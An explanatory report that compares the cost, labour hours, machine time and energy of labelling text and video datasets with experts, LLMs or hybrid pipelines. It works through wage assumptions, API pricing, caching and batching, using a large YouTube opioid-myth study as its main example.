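# Cost, time and energy of labelling large text and video datasets with experts, language models or both

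## What has to be counted when labelling methods are compared?

Annotation, or labelling, means assigning each item in a dataset one or more categories according to written guidelines. A linguist might label every "they" in a collection of forum posts as singular or plural, and a health researcher might label videos by whether they repeat a medical myth. Researchers use the labels to count how common something is or to train a small program that can label new items. For a long time people did most of this work by hand, but around 2021 researchers began giving it to large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can follow written instructions.

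Suppose a city council has received 12,000 comments on a planned cycle lane and wants to know whether each one supports the plan, opposes it or does neither. The council could pay experts to read every comment, or it could send every comment to an LLM, which is full LLM labelling. It could also use a hybrid pipeline, in which a cheap method, such as a small classifier on an ordinary computer, labels most comments and passes the doubtful ones to an LLM or a person. The share passed on is the deferral rate. At a deferral rate of 20%, 2,400 comments still need the more expensive treatment. *MYTHTRIAGE* (Jung, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of all three options for checking 164,085 YouTube videos for myths about opioid addiction.

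### Three kinds of time

If an expert needs 30 seconds per comment, the council's job takes 100 labour hours (hours of paid human work). If four experts each spend five hours a week on it, the elapsed time is five weeks.

Now suppose an LLM does the labelling. It takes 3 seconds per comment, so the machine time (the summed running time of all the calls) is 10 hours. The council's program sends 20 comments at once, so it finishes in half an hour. A member of staff then spends five hours over two days labelling 600 of the comments by hand to check how far the model can be trusted. The job's length can correctly be given as five hours of staff time, ten hours of machine time or two days of elapsed time. Wages depend on the first figure, electricity and hardware rental on the second, and meeting a deadline on the third.

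Published comparisons often mix machine running time with labour hours. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model label 414 spoken stories in about 3 hours, after which people checked every file in about 21 hours. They compare the total of 24 hours with an estimated 69 hours of purely manual work, a saving of 65%. In labour hours alone the saving is 70% (21 against 69, a figure the paper does not give). The difference is small because the model was fast. But the same researchers also ran a smaller model on a rented graphics processor, and it needed 38 hours for just 64 stories. At that pace, all 414 would take about 246 hours. With 21 hours of checking, the total would be about 267 hours, nearly four times the estimate for manual work, although people would still work for only 21 of them.

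*Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2022) compares 14 minutes for the model with 1,000 minutes for human labellers. The 14 minutes are elapsed time with five processes running in parallel, so the total machine time was about 70 minutes if all five were busy throughout. The 1,000 minutes are working time and exclude preparing instructions and training the labellers.

### Tokens, watt-hours and emissions

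LLM providers measure text in tokens, which are often only part of a word. The API price is what a provider charges for using its model over the internet, usually per million tokens, with a higher rate for output text than for input text. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (Morin and Marttinen Larsson, 2025) reports that in 2025 OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5. If the council's instructions run to 400 tokens, a comment to 100 and the answer to 10, one label costs $0.00073 at those rates, and 12,000 labels cost $8.70. Most of that pays for the instructions, which in this simple set-up are sent again with every comment.

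The choice of model matters far more than such details. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) estimates prices per prediction from $0.00002 to $0.28, a factor of 14,000, so a cost for "LLM labelling" means little without the model's name.

A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour, and 1,000 Wh make a kilowatt-hour (kWh). Emissions are calculated by multiplying energy use by the grid emission factor, the kilograms of carbon dioxide emitted per kWh in a given place and year. Jung and colleagues assumed 3 Wh per query, an estimate from 2023, and the US average of 0.374 kg per kWh. On those assumptions, the council's 12,000 queries would use 36 kWh and cause about 13.5 kg of carbon dioxide emissions.

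### Fixed cost and cost per label

All three options fit one formula:

**total cost = fixed cost + number of labels × cost per label**

or C = F + N × c. The fixed cost F covers whatever the researchers must do once, however large the dataset: writing guidelines, designing and testing a prompt, perhaps training a small model. It also covers the gold-standard set, a small set of items that someone, usually an expert, labels with special care and against which the researchers check all other labels. The same formula holds for hours, with fixed hours plus N times the hours per label, and for energy, with the energy for training plus N times the energy per label. Labour hours and machine time each need a formula of their own.

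Dividing the total cost by N gives the average cost per label, F/N + c. When c is tiny, nearly all of the cost is fixed, and which method is cheaper depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose the council pays $30 an hour. The guidelines take 8 hours, and the LLM route needs another 7 hours for the prompt, plus the 5 hours of hand labelling.

| Invented example | Experts | Full LLM labelling |
|---|---|---|
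| Fixed cost | $240 (8 hours) | $600 (20 hours) |
| Cost per label | $0.25 | $0.00073 |
| Total for 1,200 comments | $540 | $601 |
| Total for 12,000 comments | $3,240 | $609 |

Liyanarachchi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment*, estimate that setting up their hybrid pipeline takes 20 to 25 expert hours, and warn that it may not be worth doing for fewer than 1,000 lines of lyrics. At their labelling speed of 120 lines an hour, three people who each label 1,000 lines by hand need 25 hours in total, about as long as the set-up alone.

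N is the number of labels, which can be several times the number of items. The gold-standard set of Jung and colleagues has 310 videos but 2,480 labels, because the experts judged each video on eight myths. Having three people judge every item also triples the cost of human labelling. Liyanarachchi and colleagues put the cost of human labelling for 42,000 lines at A$87,500, with three annotators per song. At 120 lines an hour and A$25 an hour, one pass costs A$8,750 and three cost A$26,250. Their total is the price of ten passes, so it is more than three times too high, though even A$26,250 is far more than the API bill of under A$75.

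### A label of stated quality

A wrong label may be worthless or even harmful, however cheap it is. A fair comparison therefore uses labels of a stated quality, and that quality has to be measured against a gold-standard set.

Plain accuracy, the share of correct labels, can mislead here. If 90% of the council's comments neither support nor oppose the plan, a labeller who writes "neither" every time is 90% accurate and useless. Researchers therefore often report macro F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common categories equal weight. For each category one first computes

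F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of items that the labeller rightly put in the category, FP the number wrongly put there and FN the number missed. Macro F1 is the plain average over the categories. The lazy labeller scores 0.95 on "neither" and 0 on both others, so the macro F1 is 0.32.

Accuracy and macro F1 can rank real systems differently. When Jung and colleagues trained a small model in several ways on a myth with few clear examples, the version with the best accuracy (0.816) had a macro F1 of 0.613, while a plainer version had a macro F1 of 0.622 and an accuracy of 0.790. They judged the versions by macro F1, but that measure is unstable when a category is almost empty. In one of their check samples, only one of 100 videos supported a particular myth, so mislabelling that video would have reduced its category's score to zero.

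Which group of labellers is cheaper can depend on the unit counted. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), students and crowdworkers (people who take on small paid tasks online) labelled uses of "they". The crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples and the students $68.75. But Hartmann had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers, which raised the crowdworkers' cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. If nobody's work is discarded and only correct examples are counted, the crowdworkers are cheaper, at $59.82 per 100 against $85.13 for the students. The choice therefore depends on whether the researcher can accept a dataset in which almost a third of the labels are wrong, and these figures don't settle how to price those errors.

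### The same system boundary on both sides

The system boundary of an estimate determines which costs or emissions are included. In the council's table, the boundary is inconsistent. The LLM total includes five hours for a gold-standard set, but the expert total does not, although experts also make mistakes. Adding the $150 for those hours to the expert total for 1,200 comments raises it from $540 to $690, which makes the LLM cheaper at both dataset sizes.

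In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared crowdworkers with GPT-5.2 at labelling German TikTok comments, some hostile to immigrants. They counted only costs that grow with the number of comments. They left out design costs for both methods, which is reasonable because GPT-5.2's prompt reused the human guidelines word for word. They calculated a cost of $0.083 per human label and $0.001 per GPT-5.2 label.

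Even this comparison counts a shared cost only on the human side. The human figure divides the crowd's full $416 by 5,000 comments, but three or six people judged each of 1,200 of those comments to build the gold-standard set, which the researchers also needed to test the LLM. By a count from the paper's description, the crowd made 8,150 judgements, more than half of them for that set. A single human judgement cost about $0.051, nearly fifty times the LLM's price, so the LLM is still much cheaper, but by a smaller margin.

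Unpaid work is also easy to overlook. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowdworkers finished each study within two days for about £828, while students took several weeks and received course credit. A comparison based only on money would leave out the students' hours.

Hartmann declines to put a dollar figure on the LLMs because AI companies sell their services at a loss and prices leave out environmental damage. This is a fair objection when estimating what labelling costs society, but a much weaker one when budgeting a project, since the researcher pays exactly the API price. In both cases, LLMs and human labellers should be treated the same way. If an estimate includes data centre costs that the API price leaves out, it should also include the costs of human labour that the wage leaves out.

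### How low cost became the main argument

The first studies counted few of the costs and reported very large savings. In *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3, at the time OpenAI's largest language model, at $0.00004 per token. With n worked examples in the prompt, a label cost roughly the length of the text in tokens × (n + 1) × $0.00004, or about a fifth of a cent for a sentence from a film review. They priced human labels at $0.11 each, a crowdsourcing rate. They then trained smaller models on each kind of label and compared the cost of reaching the same performance. On the film reviews, $1.10 worth of GPT-3 labels did as well as $27.50 worth of human ones, a saving of 96%. Across nine tasks, the savings ranged from 50% to 96%. These savings apply to small budgets, and human labels produced better models when there was ample money. Wang and colleagues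 acknowledge that they ignored the cost of choosing prompts and selecting human labellers.

Ding and colleagues followed with a later version of GPT-3, again using film reviews. A small model trained on 6,000 GPT-3 labels was slightly more accurate than one trained on 3,000 human labels (89.3% against 88.5%), and the GPT-3 labels cost about a tenth as much. That cost figure is often repeated, but their test on finding names of people, algorithms and the like in texts about AI is less well remembered. In that test, 100 GPT-3 labels cost $15.39, only slightly less than the lowest human estimate of $17, and the model trained on them scored 23, compared with 42 for human labels.

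By 2024, low cost was a standard selling point of labelling with language models. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) reviewed twelve studies in *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*, including one from 2023 in which Gilardi and colleagues found ChatGPT about 30 times as cost-effective as crowdworkers. Pavlovic and Poesio also warn that most of the tests were in English and that small changes to a prompt can change the labels.

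Wang and colleagues correctly expected API prices to fall. In 2025, GPT-5's input price per token was 1/32 of what they had paid. As labels get cheaper, the work that the early studies left out makes up a larger share of the total cost. Morin and Marttinen Larsson obtained 143,933 classifications for about $104, or 0.07 cents each, but this covers only API fees. Hartmann notes that the two researchers also put considerable effort into writing their prompts.

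## How many hours do experts need, and what should an hour cost?

The cost of expert labelling for the YouTube videos is the number of hours multiplied by an hourly wage, and both figures are uncertain. The hours are based on self-reports from six clinical researchers, who told Jung and colleagues that a video took them 3 minutes on average, or 8,204 hours for 164,085 videos. The wage is the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, far below what people with their training usually earn.

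### Timing the work

At this scale, each extra second per video adds 46 hours to the job, so it is worth measuring the time properly instead of relying on self-reports. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) points out that workers whose pay depends on their reported time have a reason to exaggerate it. Jung's experts worked for free and had no such reason, but they could still misremember how long they took.

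In a timed pilot, annotators label a sample in the real interface while the software records when they start and finish. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) had 21 people each judge 100 items in each of two datasets, and measured the time from the start of an item to the final rating, excluding pauses longer than 30 seconds. A rating took just under a minute, but the total rose to about 6 minutes when the judges also explained their reasoning aloud. A pilot should therefore ask for exactly what the full job will require. Jung's experts had to pick out excerpts and write a justification of about ten words, so 3 minutes might be too long an estimate for a job that needs only labels.

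The 30-second rule would not work for video, because a person may watch for minutes without touching the mouse. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports that the mean time from loading a video to submitting its labels was 190 seconds without AI suggestions and 146 seconds with them. The task was different, but the 190-second mean makes 3 minutes look plausible.

Breaks are harder to deal with. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) used medians because people marking errors in machine translations paused for anything from minutes to hours. A median is fine for comparing two methods, but it gives the wrong total when a few items take very long. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), the first round of labelling took a mean of 6.56 minutes per text and a median of 5.49, so a budget based on the median would have been 16% too low. Removing the breaks and using the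 mean is better.

The same figures can help in choosing the size of a pilot. The standard deviation was 3.99 minutes, so a pilot of 200 texts would estimate the mean to within about 0.55 minutes either way (1.96 × 3.99 / √200), or 8%. This assumes that the 200 times are independent, which is optimistic if only two or three people produce them. People also get faster with practice. The mean fell to 5.86 minutes in a repeated round, so a pilot with beginners would overstate later times by about a tenth.

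The choice of videos is a bigger problem with the 3-minute figure. Jung and colleagues deliberately chose videos about opioids for their gold-standard set, and only 13 of the 310 were irrelevant. They built the full dataset by following YouTube's recommendations from one video to the next. At the fifth and largest level of recommendations, only 1.6% of videos supported or opposed any myth, and many had nothing to do with drugs. An expert can dismiss an unrelated music video in seconds. If four in five videos took one minute and the rest took three, the average would be 1.4 minutes and the whole job would take 3,829 hours, less than half the published figure. These proportions are hypothetical, but a pilot with a few hundred randomly chosen videos would have provided real estimates.

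Estimates from pilots can also be badly wrong. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* describes requesters (the people who post paid tasks online) who set a flat rate from a pilot and paid 168% more than the actual working time required. In another case, workers ended up 16% below the intended minimum wage. Guessing from a task's description is no more reliable. *TurkScanner* (2019) describes a program that predicts the hourly pay of small online tasks it has not seen before. Its error in working time was larger than 75% for about three in ten tasks. Times from other projects don't carry over well either, because they depend on the software and the instructions, as *Action-Agnostic Point-Level Supervision for Temporal Action Detection* (2024) warns about its own measurements.

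### From minutes per item to labour hours

The time per item is only one part of the total. A fuller estimate is

**labour hours = N × k × t × (1 + b) + N × d × a + T**

Here N is the number of items, k is the number of people who judge each one, and t is the time per judgement in hours. The term b is the extra time for breaks and administration, as a share of labelling time. People disagree on a share d of the items, and a is the time in hours needed to settle each one. T is the time for training and discussing the guidelines.

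The number of annotators matters most. Jung and colleagues base their estimate on one expert per video, but note that three is standard, which would triple both time and cost and bring the YouTube job to 24,613 hours. For their own gold-standard set, they used two to six experts per video and collected 780 judgements, or about 2.5 per video.

When the experts disagreed, the first author read their notes, watched the video and decided, which added roughly one more pass through the video. Checking can take nearly as long as labelling. In *ORCA* (2026), a test of how well LLMs translate data science code, experts spent about 20 minutes on each of the smaller tasks, and verification took another 15. The whole project took about 1,400 hours.

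Experts' hours also include breaks and administration. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) reports a median session of 43.8 minutes, including 7.9 minutes not spent labelling. That adds about 22% to the labelling time, though the share would be smaller in longer sessions. But longer sessions bring fatigue, which *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024) lists among the human weaknesses that LLMs don't share.

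Suppose that three experts judge every YouTube video, breaks add 10%, 15% of videos need a further 3 minutes to settle a disagreement, and training takes 60 hours in total. The formula gives 27,074 + 1,231 + 60 = 28,365 hours, about three and a half times the published estimate. The 10%, the 15% and the 60 hours are guesses, but most of the increase comes from using three experts. A project that can't afford three could have a second person label only a random 5% of the videos to measure agreement, which would raise the original 8,204 hours to 8,614.

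Six experts working 40 hours a week would need about 34 weeks for one judgement per video, and about 103 weeks for three. Jung and colleagues call manual labelling of the dataset infeasible. For a single pass, the obstacle is money and staff more than time. 34 weeks is not long for a research project, but few projects can have six clinical researchers label videos full-time for that long.

Readers of published work can rarely check such estimates. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 labelling tasks in papers on language technology and found that the papers often leave out training, pay and how disagreements were handled. For their own gold-standard set, at least two people, with a third where necessary, recorded up to 26 details about each of 72 tasks. This cost about €6,300 in staff time, or €87.50 per task.

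### The minimum-wage assumption

Jung and colleagues use $7.25 an hour explicitly as a lower bound. Aguda, Siddagangappa and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators*, assume the same wage and 45 seconds per item for crowdworkers labelling 3,598 sentences from company reports. They report a cost of $389 for one annotator, but their inputs give $326. Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, use the same wage for people writing a page of text, and say that it excludes benefits and other costs.

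Assuming a low wage is safe for deciding which method costs less, because an LLM that is cheaper than someone on the legal minimum wage is also cheaper than anyone who earns more. But it is a bad basis for a budget or for estimating the size of the saving. The API bill stays the same whatever experts earn, so underestimating the cost of their labour underestimates the saving by the same amount.

| Cost of an expert hour | One expert per video | Three experts per video | Saving with GPT-4o instead of one expert |
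|---|---|---|---|
| $7.25 | $59,000 | $178,000 | 63% |
| $15 | $123,000 | $369,000 | 82% |
| $40 | $328,000 | $985,000 | 93% |
| $100 | $820,000 | $2,461,000 | 97% |

These totals are the 8,204 or 24,613 hours multiplied by each wage, and they exclude time for breaks, training or disagreements. The savings are relative to the $21,790 that Jung and colleagues estimate for full LLM labelling with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. Their hybrid pipeline, in which small classifiers pass doubtful labels on to GPT-4o, costs $1,282. With the pipeline, the saving grows from about $58,000 to $819,000 as the expert total rises, but the percentage saving only rises from 98% to 99.8% because it cannot exceed 100%.

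The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, but much of the United States has a higher legal minimum. CBS News (2026) reports that 88 states, cities and counties are raising their minimums in 2026, most of them to $15 or more. New York City's is now $17. The $7.25 rate still applies in states without their own minimum, such as Alabama, according to the Department of Labor's *State Minimum Wage Laws* (2026).

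### What clinical and research staff earn

Jung's six experts were undergraduate and graduate research assistants and full-time professionals at a US medical school. No single occupation matches that mix, but official statistics give a range of wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists median wages for May 2025, which exclude what employers pay for benefits such as health insurance. In June 2026, wages made up 70.0% of compensation costs per hour worked for private employers and 61.2% for state and local governments, according to the Bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). The full cost is therefore about 1.43 or 1.63 times the wage.

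| Occupation | Median hourly wage | With private employer's costs | Bill for 8,204 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance abuse and mental health counsellors | $28.53 | $40.76 | $334,000 |
| Social science research assistants | $29.81 | $42.59 | $349,000 |
| Registered nurses | $46.90 | $67.00 | $550,000 |
| Clinical and counselling psychologists | $48.36 | $69.09 | $567,000 |
| Medical scientists | $49.72 | $71.03 | $583,000 |
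| Psychiatrists | $135.51 | $193.59 | $1,588,000 |

The last two columns are approximate because they apply the average private-sector ratio to every occupation. A team of research assistants and medical scientists would cost between $43 and $71 an hour, six to ten times the minimum wage. Having experts judge every video once would therefore realistically cost about $350,000 to $580,000, compared with the $59,500 that Jung and colleagues give.

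Projects often pay experts less than the typical wage in their field. The ORCA experts had five to ten years of professional experience in data science and received $24 an hour, while the median for data scientists in the United States is $57.80. Jung's experts received nothing. Relying on unpaid volunteers works for 310 videos but not for 164,085.

Higher wages also make the automatic methods somewhat more expensive, since they too need a gold-standard set. The 780 judgements for this set took 39 hours, at 3 minutes each. At a research assistant's full cost of $42.59 an hour, that comes to about $1,660, more than the $1,282 estimated for the entire hybrid pipeline. Experts who label by hand also need a gold-standard set, so the difference in dollars between the methods stays the same. But a similar project would need to budget for the set in addition to the $1,282.

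### Break-even wages

Instead of choosing a wage, one can ask how low it would have to be for people to cost no more than the machine. The break-even wage is the machine's bill divided by the labour hours:

**break-even wage = cost of the automatic method / labour hours**

For GPT-4o this is $21,790 / 8,204, or about $2.66 an hour, and for the hybrid pipeline it is $1,282 / 8,204, or about $0.16. With three experts per video, the figures fall to $0.89 and $0.05. These amounts have to cover everything the employer pays, including benefits.

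The result depends as much on speed as on pay. If experts needed only 1.4 minutes per video, as in the invented example above, the break-even wage against GPT-4o would rise to $5.69 an hour. At $7.25 an hour, they would match GPT-4o's price if they averaged 66 seconds per video, which is conceivable for a dataset full of irrelevant videos. At $40 an hour, they would have to average 12 seconds, which is barely enough to read a title and a description. For the financial sentences, Aguda and colleagues put GPT-4's cost at $24 to $51, depending on the prompt. Dividing that by the 45 hours of human work they assumed gives a break-even wage of $0.53 to $1.13 an hour.

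No legal wage in the United States comes near these levels, but some wages elsewhere do. Ren and colleagues also made their comparison for India, where official minimum wages for most sectors are above $6 a day, or $0.75 an hour over eight hours. At $0.75 an hour, one pass through the YouTube videos would cost about $6,150 and three passes would cost $18,460, which is still less than the GPT-4o bill. The hybrid pipeline would still be far cheaper. But $0.75 is a low general minimum, and the YouTube job needs people who know addiction medicine and understand American slang for drugs. If such a person costs more than about $21 for an eight-hour day, GPT-4o is cheaper even for a single pass.

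### Crowd pay and the ethical objection

Crowdworkers cost less than clinical staff, but an hour of their labelling can cost the researcher much more than the worker earns for an hour at the computer. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, recorded 2,676 people doing 3.8 million tasks on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25. The average requester paid more than $11 an hour, but most workers earned less because low-paying requesters posted far more of the work, and because workers spent unpaid time searching for tasks and doing work that they never submitted or that requesters rejected.

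At $2 an hour, crowdworkers would cost $16,400 for 8,204 hours, again less than GPT-4o. But using them for the YouTube videos is hardly realistic, because they lack the medical knowledge. Jung and colleagues also avoided them to keep harmful material away from people unprepared for it.

Platforms also charge fees, which add to the cost of an hour as an employer's overheads do. Crowdworkers on Prolific earned £9 an hour for labelling the German restaurant reviews in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. If a platform's fee were a quarter of the pay (an invented rate), each hour would cost the researcher £11.25.

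Many people think it is unethical to pay the minimum wage for this work. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021) reproduces a scale on which crowdworkers rate requesters. Pay below $7.25 an hour is red, $7.25 to $10 is orange, and above $10 is green. By that standard, $7.25 is barely tolerable for tasks that need no training. Paying clinical researchers the same rate gives their years of study no value, and repeating the figure in many papers can make it look normal. Local minimum wages are also disputed. *Design Activism for Minimum Wage Crowd Work* (2017) proposed that requesters pay at least the minimum wage of each worker's region, which it put at $0.28 an hour for India. Some workers replied that pay should depend on performance and merit, not location.

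Jung and colleagues used a lower bound for expert pay, which they could fairly say is not a pay offer. At $40 an hour, their hybrid pipeline would have saved 99.6% of the expert bill instead of the 98% they reported, so a decent wage would have made their case slightly stronger.

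## What does an LLM charge for the same work, and how long does it take?

An API bill depends on the number of calls and the length of each one:

**API cost = calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)**

For the YouTube job, Jung and colleagues assumed one call per myth, or eight per video and 1,312,680 in total. An average call had 6,067 input tokens, including five worked examples, and 144 output tokens, which costs 1.66 cents at GPT-4o's prices of $2.50 and $10 per million tokens. Input accounts for 91% of that, although an output token costs four times as much, because there are about 42 input tokens for each output token. Halving the prompt would therefore save far more than halving the answer.

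### The YouTube job at December 2026 prices

GPT-4o is an old model. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for high-volume work such as classification, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. It listed Claude Fable 5.2, which is for demanding reasoning, at $8 and $40. The table applies these prices to the YouTube job.

| Model | Eight calls per video | Same, in batch | One call per video | Same, in batch |
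|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $891 | $445 | $218 | $109 |
| GPT-4o | $21,800 | $10,900 | $4,970 | $2,480 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $71,300 | $35,600 | $17,400 | $8,700 |

None of these totals comes from a published study, though GPT-4o's first figure matches the published $21,790 apart from rounding. They are based on the assumptions that all three models split the text into the same number of tokens, that the newer ones write no hidden reasoning, and that every call succeeds the first time. The columns for one call per video are based on 7,500 input tokens, which is a guess, and eight times the usual output.

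Claude Fable costs about 80 times as much as Claude Haiku. Haiku could label everything for less than the $1,282 that Jung and colleagues estimate for their hybrid pipeline with GPT-4o. Fable, at eight calls per video and without discounts, would cost more than an expert paid the federal minimum wage. An expert would cost the same as Fable at $8.69 an hour and the same as Haiku at $0.11 an hour. Research assistants, at their full cost of $42.59 an hour, would cost about five times as much as Fable.

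OpenAI's prices covered a similar range in September 2026. GPT-6 Luna cost the same as Haiku, and GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50, so the YouTube job would cost $89,100 with Astra.

The assumed token counts may be too low. Anthropic warns that its newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones. If the difference from GPT-4o were also 30%, Haiku would cost about $1,160 and Fable about $92,700. A researcher can check this on a few hundred videos before starting, using Anthropic's token-counting tool.

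Both companies halve their prices for batch processing, which means submitting many requests together and collecting the answers later. Few labelling projects need an answer within seconds, so most should take the discount.

Asking for all eight labels in one call cuts the bill by about three quarters, because the model reads the video's text and the worked examples once instead of eight times. This assumes that the same five examples work for every myth, but Jung and colleagues wrote five for each. A combined prompt with all forty might be 34,500 tokens long, and Fable's bill would then fall only to about $52,900.

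A combined prompt could also be less accurate. The published scores come from prompts about one myth each, so the researcher would have to check the new prompt against the gold-standard set before relying on the saving. In Hartmann's study of "they", GPT-5 did worse when it also had to decide whether to look up the surrounding discussion, and Hartmann recommends giving the model such steps separately. That task differs from judging eight myths at once, but the result is another reason to test the combined prompt.

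### Worked examples and stored prompts

The five worked examples account for about $11,700 of GPT-4o's $21,800 cost if they take up 3,567 of the 6,067 input tokens. That token count is a guess that allows 2,000 tokens for the video's own text and 500 for instructions. The examples were probably worth including, because Jung and colleagues found that they raised GPT-4o's macro F1 by between 0.044 and 0.25, depending on the myth.

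Caching makes long examples much cheaper. The provider stores the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later call starts with exactly the same text. The fixed text therefore has to come first, as the instructions do in Jung's prompts. If the video's title came first, each prompt would differ from the previous one almost immediately, and the provider could reuse nothing.

Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes. Each reuse then costs a tenth of the normal price with Haiku and a fortieth with Fable. For GPT-4o the discount is only half, according to OpenAI's *Pricing*. If the 4,067 tokens of instructions and examples came from the cache in every call, the bills for eight calls per video would be:

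| Model | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $891 | $410 |
| GPT-4o | $21,800 | $15,100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $71,300 | $29,600 |

These figures leave out the charge for storing the text, which is tiny if the calls for each myth follow each other closely. They also depend heavily on the guess that each call includes 2,000 tokens of video text. With 4,000 tokens, Fable would cost $50,100 with caching.

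Anthropic lets customers combine caching with the batch discount, which could bring the $29,600 down to $14,800.

With caching and one call per video, output becomes the largest cost. Fable would cost about $10,400 before any batch discount, including $7,600 for output. Most of that output is the short excerpt and justification that Jung and colleagues requested along with the label, because earlier research had found that models label more accurately when they explain their answers. A project on a tight budget could test whether labels alone are good enough.

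### Hidden reasoning, retries and repeated runs

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers charge for these reasoning tokens as output even if the user never sees them. Google, for example, states that its output price includes "thinking tokens". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five settings for reasoning effort, from low to max, and none that turns reasoning off. The $89,100 for Astra is therefore a minimum.

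Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for Haiku, Fable, Luna and Astra. With Jung's prompt, about 1,360 reasoning tokens per call would double the bill for any of them. If Astra used 1,000 reasoning tokens per call (an invented figure), the YouTube job would cost $154,700. A pilot should record the output tokens that the provider bills, because the visible answer may not include all of them.

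OpenAI argues in its announcement of Astra that the model finishes tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries, which lowers the cost per task. That may well be true of programming, where the model writes a lot. The saving is much smaller for labelling, because most of the tokens are in the prompt and a better model has to read just as many.

Retries usually cost little. Google Cloud doesn't charge for requests that fail with an error. An answer in the wrong format still costs full price, but if 2% of answers are unusable, repeating those calls adds only about 2% to the bill.

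Labelling every item five times costs five times as much as labelling it once. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* had an LLM label each restaurant review sentence five times and kept the labels that most runs agreed on. On the simpler of its two tasks, the average agreement between runs was 97.2 out of 100, so the extra runs can't have changed many labels. On the harder task, where the model also had to pick out the exact words, it was 90.2. Running a few hundred items several times is a cheap way to find out whether repetition is worth paying for.

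Tools such as web search can cost more than the model's tokens. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches. If Haiku made one search for every YouTube label, the searches would add $13,100 to its token bill of $891, not counting the tokens in the search results.

### When a model costs as much as people

In the restaurant review study, the cost of LLM labelling depends heavily on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* assumes about 10,000 tokens per example. At $0.05 to $0.25 per million tokens, a model that the researchers run themselves would cost at most $0.0025 per example. GPT-5.2 Pro, at $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens, would cost about $0.36. Crowdworkers cost £0.41 per example, including platform fees, with three people labelling each one.

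At an assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, the crowd's £0.41 is about $0.55. At $0.36, GPT-5.2 Pro is still a third cheaper, but about 1,100 more output tokens per example would make it more expensive than three people. The $0.36 is consistent with about 9,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The researchers calculated this price without using GPT-5.2 Pro. The LLM labels in their dataset came from Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller model that they ran themselves.

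Labelling the YouTube videos with GPT-5.2 Pro would cost $199,000 at eight calls per video, compared with $178,000 for three experts per video at the federal minimum wage.

A cheap model only saves money if its labels are good enough. GPT-4o-mini could have labelled the whole dataset for about $1,310, but in Jung's tests its macro F1 averaged 0.72 across the eight myths, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4o. It scored 0.63 on the myth that only certain kinds of people become addicted.

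The gap may have narrowed since then. In Hartmann's study, Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 90.8% of the pronouns correctly and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 91.7%, at 20 times the price per token. Both beat the 86.2% accuracy of a majority vote of 48 human annotators. The models could search the web for context, while the annotators could look it up through a link. Labelling pronouns is a different task from labelling opioid myths, but a researcher starting today should try the cheapest model first and move up only if it fails on the gold-standard set.

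### Machine time and elapsed time

Jung and colleagues measured 3.4 seconds per call and multiplied that by the number of calls to get about 1,240 hours of machine time. That is 52 days if the program makes the calls one at a time. Running 50 calls at once would cut it to about 25 hours, and running 200 would cut it to about 6 hours, for the same price and with no more human work.

Rate limits put a ceiling on this. Providers restrict how much each customer can send per minute, and Anthropic raises the limits in steps as customers move to higher usage tiers. Fifty parallel calls of this length would use about 5.5 million tokens per minute. Suppose that the account allows only 2 million. The whole job involves 8.15 billion tokens, so it would take at least 68 hours however many calls the program tried to run in parallel. In general,

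**elapsed time ≥ the larger of (machine time / parallel calls) and (total tokens / tokens allowed per minute)**

where both results have to be in the same unit. Sending one combined request per video would help on both counts, since the job would need far fewer tokens. Each call would take longer, though, because the model would write eight answers.

Reasoning models can be much slower than GPT-4o. Hartmann reports that the models took seconds to minutes per item, but didn't time them. People needed one to two hours to label 100 pronouns. At one minute per call, the YouTube job would need 21,900 hours of machine time, or 18 days with 50 parallel calls.

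Anthropic's fast mode makes Fable write up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the normal price. It makes little sense for bulk labelling, because running more calls in parallel shortens the job at no extra cost. It also can't be combined with the batch discount, so it costs four times as much as batch processing.

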